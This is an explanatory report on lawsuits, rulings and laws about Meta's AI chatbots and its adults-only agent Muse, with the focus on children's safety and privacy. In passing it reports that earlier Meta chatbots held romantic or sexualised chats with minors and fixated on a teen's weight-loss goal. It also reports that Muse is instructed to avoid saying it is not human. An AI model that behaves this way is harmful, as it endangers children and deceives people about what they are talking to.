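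Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an employee who wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group resisted. Other messages from March 2024 suggested that Zuckerberg also opposed the controls. Meta announced such controls the following year, after the Journal and Reuters had published their reports. If the messages are accurate, Meta already knew about the safeguard but adopted it only when outsiders made its absence embarrassing.

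### What the courts decided

Meta lost both of the trials it faced in early 2026 over harm to young users. Neither was mainly about AI. New Mexico filed its complaint in December 2023, well before the reports about chatbots, and the other big cases also began over social media. Only New Mexico's child safety case led to an order about chatbots.

| Case | What it was mainly about | What it did about AI chatbots | Result |
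|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | Misleading safety claims and harm from Facebook and Instagram | Banned romantic or sexualised chats with under-18s | $942 million; Meta said it would appeal |
| Los Angeles | Negligent design of Instagram and YouTube | Nothing | $3 million in damages and $3 million in recommended punitive damages; Meta has appealed |
| Multistate settlement | Addictive design, safety claims and children's data | No ban on romantic chats | Up to about $18 billion; a federal judge approved it in August |
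| New Mexico, Facebook privacy | False statements about privacy and content moderation | No reported order | $25 billion penalty in October |

In New Mexico, a jury found in March that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. Jurors were told to count people under 18 who had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks. For comparison, about 195,000 people aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico used Instagram each month in March 2024. These figures come from the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the ruling that followed a second trial, held before a judge.

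In that ruling, on 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Facebook and Instagram had created a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community as a whole. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly to fund treatment for young people. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), so the total of $942 million is less than six days' profit. Meta said it would appeal, and that it works hard to keep people safe and has been open about the difficulties. The judge also noted that the company had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the case.

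Only a few paragraphs of the ruling concern chatbots, but they are the closest any court has come to addressing the concerns about Muse. Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, had testified about how adults and adolescents could use Meta's chatbots for sexualised interactions. Biedscheid noted that Meta had spent a lot of time in its defence proving that teenagers often get round its age checks and safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that they didn't use its chatbots as intended. He concluded that such misuse was to be expected, and ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised conversations between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. Adults there also may not use the chatbots to simulate such an interaction with a minor.

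It isn't clear whether this ban covers Muse, which Meta launched a month later. The wording, "Meta's artificial intelligence chatbots", is broad enough to include it, and the ban protects all users under 18, including those who lied about their age. But elsewhere in the ruling the judge limited his orders to Facebook and Instagram and expressly left out WhatsApp, where people can also use Muse. Meta could argue that a separate app for adults falls outside the case.

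The ban applies only in New Mexico, and Meta had no deadline for carrying it out, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Meta's obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond.

The Los Angeles case has even less to do with AI. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, blamed a childhood addiction to social media for making her mental health worse. A jury found that negligence by Meta and by YouTube's owner, Google, was a substantial factor in harming her. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos because federal law largely protects companies from liability for what other people post. The trial judge refused to throw out the verdict, and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta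 says teenage mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app. Muse has no endless feed, so the verdict has little relevance to it.

The multistate settlement also concerned Facebook and Instagram. The states accused Meta of designing addictive features and misleading the public about safety, according to the Alabama Attorney General's office (2026). The settlement's headline value is higher than Meta's firm commitment to the states, which is $12.19 billion over ten years. The sum rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). A federal judge approved the deal on the day the parties announced it, Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue,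 according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, quotes New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, calling the settlement "real progress." Torrez regretted, however, that it lacked his state's ban on romantic chatbot conversations with minors. Other critics wanted limits on recommendation algorithms. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the agreement groundbreaking and urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. The agreement gives little direct protection to a teenager who gains access to Muse, whatever its merits for Instagram.

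### The privacy penalty

The settlement included a children's privacy claim, in which the states alleged that Meta had broken federal law by collecting data about children, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). That claim is separate from the year's largest privacy case, which ended with a court-ordered penalty rather than a settlement.

On 21 October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation, according to the Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) says Torrez presented the verdict as a warning to technology companies. The sum equals about five months of Meta's 2025 profit, which makes it a much more serious penalty than the one in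 the child safety case. A higher court could still reduce or overturn it.

The jury found that Meta lied wilfully on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Some of the statements were about hate speech and misinformation rather than personal data. Others concerned Facebook's investigation of outside app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a quiz app. People who took the quiz gave the app access to information about their friends, who had never used it. Those friends were in much the same position as non-users are with Muse, because someone else had clicked "agree".

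### How much of this applies to Muse?

Muse is a different product from Meta AI, with its own model and internal instructions, so a fault that testers found in one in 2025 may not exist in the other more than a year later. The biggest difference is that Muse has no teenage accounts. The Journal found chatbots that behaved badly with users Meta had registered as minors, and Meta can't repeat that exact failure on a service that registers only adults. The New Mexico ruling also suggests that an age limit of 18 is workable. Biedscheid thought Meta could establish the age of people near 18 fairly easily, because they usually have identification and enough of a history online, but would find it far harder for those near 13.

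The safeguards Meta added later mostly depend on it knowing that an account belongs to a teenager. If a 14-year-old tells Instagram her real age, Meta can keep her away from AI characters and offer her parents some controls. But if she gives Muse a false age, Meta has no reason to apply these protections, so the changes that made its older chatbots safer for teenagers don't help her there.

It would help if Muse changed its behaviour when a user's age became obvious during a conversation. A tester could check this by telling Muse, partway through an ordinary chat on an adult account, that the user is 13, then seeing whether it becomes more careful and stays that way the next day. Meta could also publish its internal instructions on this. After the events of 2025, parents have good reason to want to read the rule itself, not just hear that one exists.

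Biedscheid's point about misuse applies almost equally to Muse, because it concerns how teenagers behave rather than any particular chatbot. Meta has argued in court that teenagers regularly get round its age checks, so it should expect some of them to do so on Muse.

The record also weakens any assurance based on internal review. Meta's reviewers reportedly approved the rule about "sensual" chats, and managers seem to have overruled safety staff who objected to the company's plans. The people who wrote Muse's instructions may have learned from this, after more than a year of lawsuits and bad publicity. But there is no public evidence that safety staff now have more power to delay or stop a product, and a cautious reviewer would have questioned the instruction that Muse should avoid mentioning "not being human" when it speaks aloud.

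Zuckerberg's reported preference for "choice and non-censorship" has also carried over to Muse. Meta defends sexual conversations on Muse as something adults can choose, and that argument is much stronger for adults than it was for teenagers.

The most useful warning from the earlier tests may be Common Sense Media's finding that Meta AI, with a fairly simple memory, kept returning to a teenager's weight-loss goal. Muse also records goals that users haven't stated and the best times to nudge them. If a 15-year-old used it, Muse could save a worrying remark about food in her file and then send her a reminder based on it late in the evening. The New Mexico judge ordered Facebook and Instagram to stop most push notifications to under-18s between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., but if the girl used a Muse account in her mother's name, no such limit would apply.

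Meta has tended to fix problems once they become public, which is mildly encouraging. It changed Meta AI after questions from the Journal and the standards after questions from Reuters, and it suspended Muse's chat-sharing feature in October after researchers exposed the leak. But this depends on somebody finding the problem. Reporters could test Meta AI by opening a teenage account, but they can't read the notes that a real family's Muse keeps about a child. A parent can read those notes but may never do so.

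## Which laws protect children from an assistant made for adults?

American law protects a child most when Meta knows that the child is using Muse. Meta is unlikely to know, because its age rule means that a child with an account has usually claimed to be an adult. European and British data protection law is broader because it covers anyone whose information a company holds, but no court appears to have applied it to an agent that keeps notes on its user's family. The rules apply differently to a girl who signs up with a false age, a child whose voice someone else's Charm picks up, and a boy who appears in his father's email.

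### A child who signs up with a false age

The main federal law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which covers personal information that online services collect from children under 13, but not from teenagers. A company has to tell parents what it collects, get a parent's verifiable consent first, and let parents see and delete the information. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each violation.

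The law applies only if a service is "directed to children" or the company has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting information from a child under 13. Under the FTC's guidance, a company that asks everyone for a birth date, without hinting at the right answer, can generally rely on what people enter. The girl's lie therefore protects Meta until it gains actual knowledge, for example if her mother writes to complain.

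The law is less clear if the girl mentions her age to Muse and it saves a note that the user is 12. Her parents could argue that Meta knows what the note says, because Muse is Meta's own software and records facts about the user on Meta's instructions. Meta could answer that Congress chose actual knowledge over a looser test of what a company should have known, and that company policy stops its staff from reading the file. No court appears to have decided whether an AI agent's notes count as its maker's knowledge. Meta plans to encrypt the file so that the company can't read it, which would strengthen its defence.

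The FTC decides whether a service is directed to children by weighing its subject matter, visual content, language and advertising, its use of animated characters, and any reliable evidence of who uses it. Amendments published in 2025 added marketing materials, reviews and the ages of people who use similar services. Critics can cite Jolly and the reviewers who were reminded of a Tamagotchi, while Meta can cite the Charm's $299 price, the adults-only terms and Muse's focus on email and shopping. Meta has the better argument for now, because companies also use cartoon mascots to sell insurance to adults and nobody has shown that children are a large part of Muse's audience. Meta would lose that advantage if it ran a Christmas campaign in toy shops.

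The amendments also added voiceprints to the definition of personal information and barred companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. If COPPA did apply to the girl's account, the ban on keeping data indefinitely would be hard to reconcile with the long memory that Meta advertises for its agent.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, is broader because it protects users of any age. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. Meta could rely on an exception for bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but that would be difficult because Muse also engages in sexual role-play and has instructions to strengthen its relationship with the user. A second exception, for voice-controlled speakers, doesn't cover devices that sustain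 a relationship. Muse probably falls within the law, though no court appears to have ruled on the question.

If so, Meta must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. It must also tell users that Muse is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The law's stronger protections include a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit images. These protections apply only to users the company knows are minors, so the girl would not get them in California either, because she gave a false age. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

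App store age laws are meant to give developers the age information they lack. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, whoever sets up a phone enters the user's age, and the phone sends an age bracket to apps that request it. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age bracket. If the girl's mother had entered the right age when setting up the girl's phone, Meta could no longer rely on the birth date the girl gave Muse. The signal wouldn't help if the girl borrowed her mother's phone, which would report an adult's age bracket.

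Utah and Texas passed stricter laws in 2025 that require app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. A federal judge blocked the Texas law that December on free speech grounds, and Texas appealed, so whether such a law is in force can depend on the latest ruling.

Congress could also change the test through COPPA 2.0, a bill that would cover companies whose knowledge of a user's age is "fairly implied" by the circumstances and extend protection to teenagers under 17. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify ages. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January. The appeal from nearly every state attorney general, which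 Law360 reported in the autumn, suggests broad support but doesn't guarantee a vote.

The girl's false age matters less in Britain. The Children's Code, a set of 15 standards from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies to online services "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18. Under the ICO's guidance, the code can also cover an adults-only service if a significant number of children use it.

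Campaigners could argue that Muse is free to start, has a mascot that children like and sits inside WhatsApp, which many teenagers already have. Meta could reply that few children want help with email, and that nobody has published evidence that a significant number use Muse. Only Meta has the data to settle this, and the ICO expects companies to assess the question and record their reasons. If the code applies, Meta must either keep children out with effective age checks or meet the code's standards for children who use Muse. One standard is that profiling should be off by default for children, which would be very hard to reconcile with Muse's hourly notes on its user's goals and habits.

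Britain's Online Safety Act also requires services that publish their own pornography, including AI-generated pornography, to use strong age checks. But the act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, exempts text-only pornography from this duty. The exemption would apparently cover Muse's written sexual role-play but not explicit pictures.

### A child recorded by someone else's Charm

U.S. federal law and most state laws allow a conversation to be recorded if one person in it consents. About a dozen states, including California, Florida and Washington, generally require everyone's consent to record a private conversation.

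If a father is taking notes with his Charm when his daughter starts telling him about school, he can lawfully record the conversation in most states because he is part of it. In states that require everyone's consent, he would also need hers. Some American courts let a parent consent for a young child if the parent reasonably believes the recording is in the child's interests, but those cases usually concern suspected abuse.

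Even the one-party rule does not protect a neighbour who leaves a Charm taking notes on the kitchen table and goes upstairs while two children talk, because no one in the conversation has agreed to be recorded. The neighbour might still avoid liability by showing that the recording was accidental, since these laws generally punish deliberate recording.

To sue Meta, a family would have to show that Meta itself was listening in. California judges disagree about when a company that supplies a recording tool counts as an outside listener. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge let customers sue over AI software that monitored their calls to other businesses, because Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so. Meta's default setting for AI training would help a family make the same argument about the Charm. Meta could answer that the owner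 pressed the button and that the Charm is only a tool, like a tape recorder.

COPPA treats a recording of a child's voice as personal information, but its knowledge requirement also applies to recordings. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for too long and failed to delete them properly when parents asked. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, so it would have been hard for Amazon to deny knowing that children used the service. Muse has no profiles for children, which makes a similar case against Meta harder to bring.

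The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version don't apply to what an individual does for purely personal or household reasons. Notes on a family conversation at home would normally qualify for this exemption. But in the 2014 Ryneš case, the EU's highest court ruled that a Czech homeowner's security camera didn't qualify because it also filmed the street. An owner who regularly used a Charm at the school gate could also lose the exemption, and would then have legal duties towards the people it recorded. National law can be stricter. In Germany, secretly recording someone's private words is a crime.

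The EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Meta may be able to comply by telling the owner during setup, even if Muse then follows an instruction never to call itself "AI" aloud. But a six-year-old who presses the button on her aunt's Charm hasn't seen the setup screen and may not realize that the voice is an AI.

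Her parents could argue that Meta has to inform her too because she is interacting with Muse. The act's preamble weakens their case. Under it, companies should consider children's needs only to the extent that the system is intended to interact with children, and Meta intends Muse for adults. A child who only overhears the Charm has an even weaker claim, because she isn't interacting with it.

### A child described in a parent's email

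COPPA covers information that a company collects from a child, and the FTC's guidance excludes information about children that comes from parents or other adults. Owen, the nine-year-old whose father's inbox mentions his asthma and his quarrel with Theo, is well within the law's age range, but Muse got its information about him from his father, his school and his clinic. Congress passed the law in 1998, when people worried about websites that asked children to fill in forms.

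Owen's mother would have a stronger argument about messages Owen wrote himself. COPPA's rule defines collection as gathering information from a child "by any means", so she could argue that Muse collects information from Owen when it reads texts he sent his father. Meta could reply that Owen sent the texts to his father, who then chose to share them. Even if she won that argument, she would have to show that Muse was directed to children or that Meta knew the texts came from a child under 13.

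Federal health and education privacy laws bind clinics and schools, but they generally stop protecting a message from a clinic or school once a parent passes it to an app.

Owen would have more rights in California. The state's consumer privacy law covers residents whether or not they use a company's product, so his mother could ask Meta what it had collected about him and have mistakes corrected. The right to deletion is narrower because it covers only information the company collected from the person concerned. She might be able to get Meta to correct a note that Owen was anxious, but not to remove the page. Meta could also object that answering her would reveal the contents of Paul's private account.

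The GDPR gives Owen rights over information about him even though he never signed up, and his parents can exercise those rights for him. Paul is probably exempt because he is managing his own family's affairs, but under the law's preamble, companies that provide the means for household activities are still covered.

Meta's duties depend on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which follows a controller's instructions. Regulators are likely to treat Meta as a controller, at least for the decision to create the pages, because Meta wrote the instruction to keep a page for every person in the user's life and chose its headings, and Paul may not know that the page exists. Also, if Meta were only a processor, nobody would have a controller's duties towards Owen, since Paul is exempt. Meta could still argue that Paul is in charge and that it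 is like a company that stores people's diaries.

A controller needs a legal basis for holding the data. Meta would probably rely on its legitimate interest in providing the service, because Muse has no way to ask everyone in an inbox for consent. TechRepublic's *Meta's Personal AI Agents Face EU Data and Profiling Rules* cites the European Data Protection Board's view that a company relying on this basis must show, case by case, that the processing is necessary and doesn't override people's rights and reasonable expectations. The GDPR gives particular weight to children's interests. A reminder about Owen's inhaler review might pass this test, but it is much harder to see why Muse needs a record of which of his parents' arguments have involved him.

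Information about Owen's asthma is health data, which has extra protection, so a legitimate interest alone isn't enough to justify storing it. Meta might argue that Paul, as a parent, can consent for his son. But Paul can't consent for Theo, so if Paul's emails mention Theo's epilepsy, Meta would need some other justification for storing that information.

The GDPR also requires a controller that gets a person's data from someone else to tell that person, usually within a month. Meta is unlikely to notify every dinner guest and classmate. It could rely on an exception for disproportionate effort, and could fairly argue that finding everyone's contact details would mean collecting still more data. But a company that uses this exception must take other steps to protect people, such as publishing a clear explanation.

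Ruth could ask Meta for a copy of Owen's page, or ask Meta to erase it. To find the page, Meta would have to search Paul's virtual machine. Its privacy policy for Muse is supposed to prevent that, and full encryption would make it impossible. Protecting Paul's privacy from Meta's staff therefore limits what Meta can do for Owen. Meta could solve this by passing Ruth's request to Paul's Muse, which could find the page and show Paul what she wants removed.

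The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, may give Owen's older sister a separate argument. TechRepublic explains that the act requires designated companies to get consent before combining people's data across certain services. If she messages her father on Instagram and Muse reads the message, only her father has agreed to the connection. Meta could say that it is delivering his own messages to his own assistant, and the point is untested.

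### Which rules are in force

Most of these laws already apply, although several are recent.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| COPPA, with the 2025 amendments | In force; companies had until 22 April 2026 to meet most new requirements |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California's Digital Age Assurance Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Texas app store law | Due on 1 January 2026; a judge blocked it in December 2025, and Texas appealed |
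| State recording-consent laws | In force |
| GDPR | In force since May 2018, with a British version since 2021 |
| Digital Markets Act consent rule | Has applied to Meta since March 2024 |
| AI Act duty to disclose AI | Has applied since 2 August 2026 |
| UK Children's Code | In force, with a transition period that ended in September 2021 |

### What Meta promised at the EU launch

Meta kept the minimum age of 18 in its EU announcement of 7 December 2026. In their reports on the announcement, Hutchinson, GeekRadar and Faisal mention no method of checking users' ages.

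The announcement gives more detail about data. According to Faisal, Meta won't use interactions that contain private messages, such as emails or Instagram direct messages, to develop its models. This partly answers a question that Meta's American launch post left open. If Meta keeps the promise, an email from Owen's school shouldn't end up in the training data. Nothing in these accounts indicates that the promise also covers what Paul types himself, or a note that Muse wrote after reading the email.

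According to a Meta help page that GeekRadar cites, a user who opts out of AI training also keeps earlier interactions out of future training. Paul could therefore opt out later, but this wouldn't undo any training already done on his chats.

Meta also repeated its assurance that users stay in control. Hutchinson objects that this control doesn't much help people who don't understand the settings. The objection matters legally in Europe, because consent under the GDPR is valid only if the person knows what they are agreeing to.

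Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises Meta in the EU because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. The DPC apparently had not published a statement on Muse by the time of the launch. In its closest earlier statement, the DPC (2025) discussed the use of adults' personal data to train AI and credited its talks with technology companies for several improvements before EU launches. That statement gives little guidance on whether an agent may keep a file about a child. The DPC has punished Meta over children's data before, fining it €405 million in 2022 over teenagers' Instagram accounts.

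### What regulators have done about Muse

British regulators were quicker to comment publicly. Three published statements within hours of Muse's UK launch, and their joint forum had written to ministers about personal AI agents eight days earlier, according to *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026).

The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) is the most useful for a child like Owen. The ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, said it had told Meta before the launch that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public includes people who never signed up, but Arnold didn't mention children or explain how a non-user could exercise this control. Under Meta's voluntary monitoring commitment, the ICO will examine the technology and feedback about it. Non-users may send little feedback, since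 most won't know that Muse has information about them.

The CMA's statement on consumer law mainly helps the account holder. The Financial Conduct Authority warned that technology companies whose agents give financial advice or make payments can't avoid financial regulation by calling themselves technology providers, according to The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). None of the three regulators announced a formal investigation of Muse in these statements.

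On 23 November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multistate investigation of Muse, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). His office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents that can come before a lawsuit. The demand covers pages "for every person in the user's life", minors' use of Muse and how well its age verification works. Knudsen hasn't named the other states.

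The August settlement doesn't give the states an easy way to deal with Muse. According to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), the settlement and a separate agreement with Texas require changes to Facebook and Instagram. Knudsen is relying on Montana's consumer protection law instead. That law has no under-13 limit and doesn't depend on whether information came from a child or a parent, so it could apply to all three cases. But the state would have to show that Meta acted unfairly or deceptively, for example by breaking promises about security. Meta might not have violated the law if it described a risky product accurately.

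The FTC hasn't announced a similar investigation of Muse. Its 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots began a year before the launch.

Meta has 30 days to answer Montana's demand, so the deadline would be about 23 December if the period began with the announcement. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* cites estimates of 14 million downloads and 11.2 million accounts by late November. Meta's documents could show for the first time how many of those accounts belong to minors. The public may not see the documents unless a state sues, as New Mexico did before it released Meta's internal messages about chatbots.
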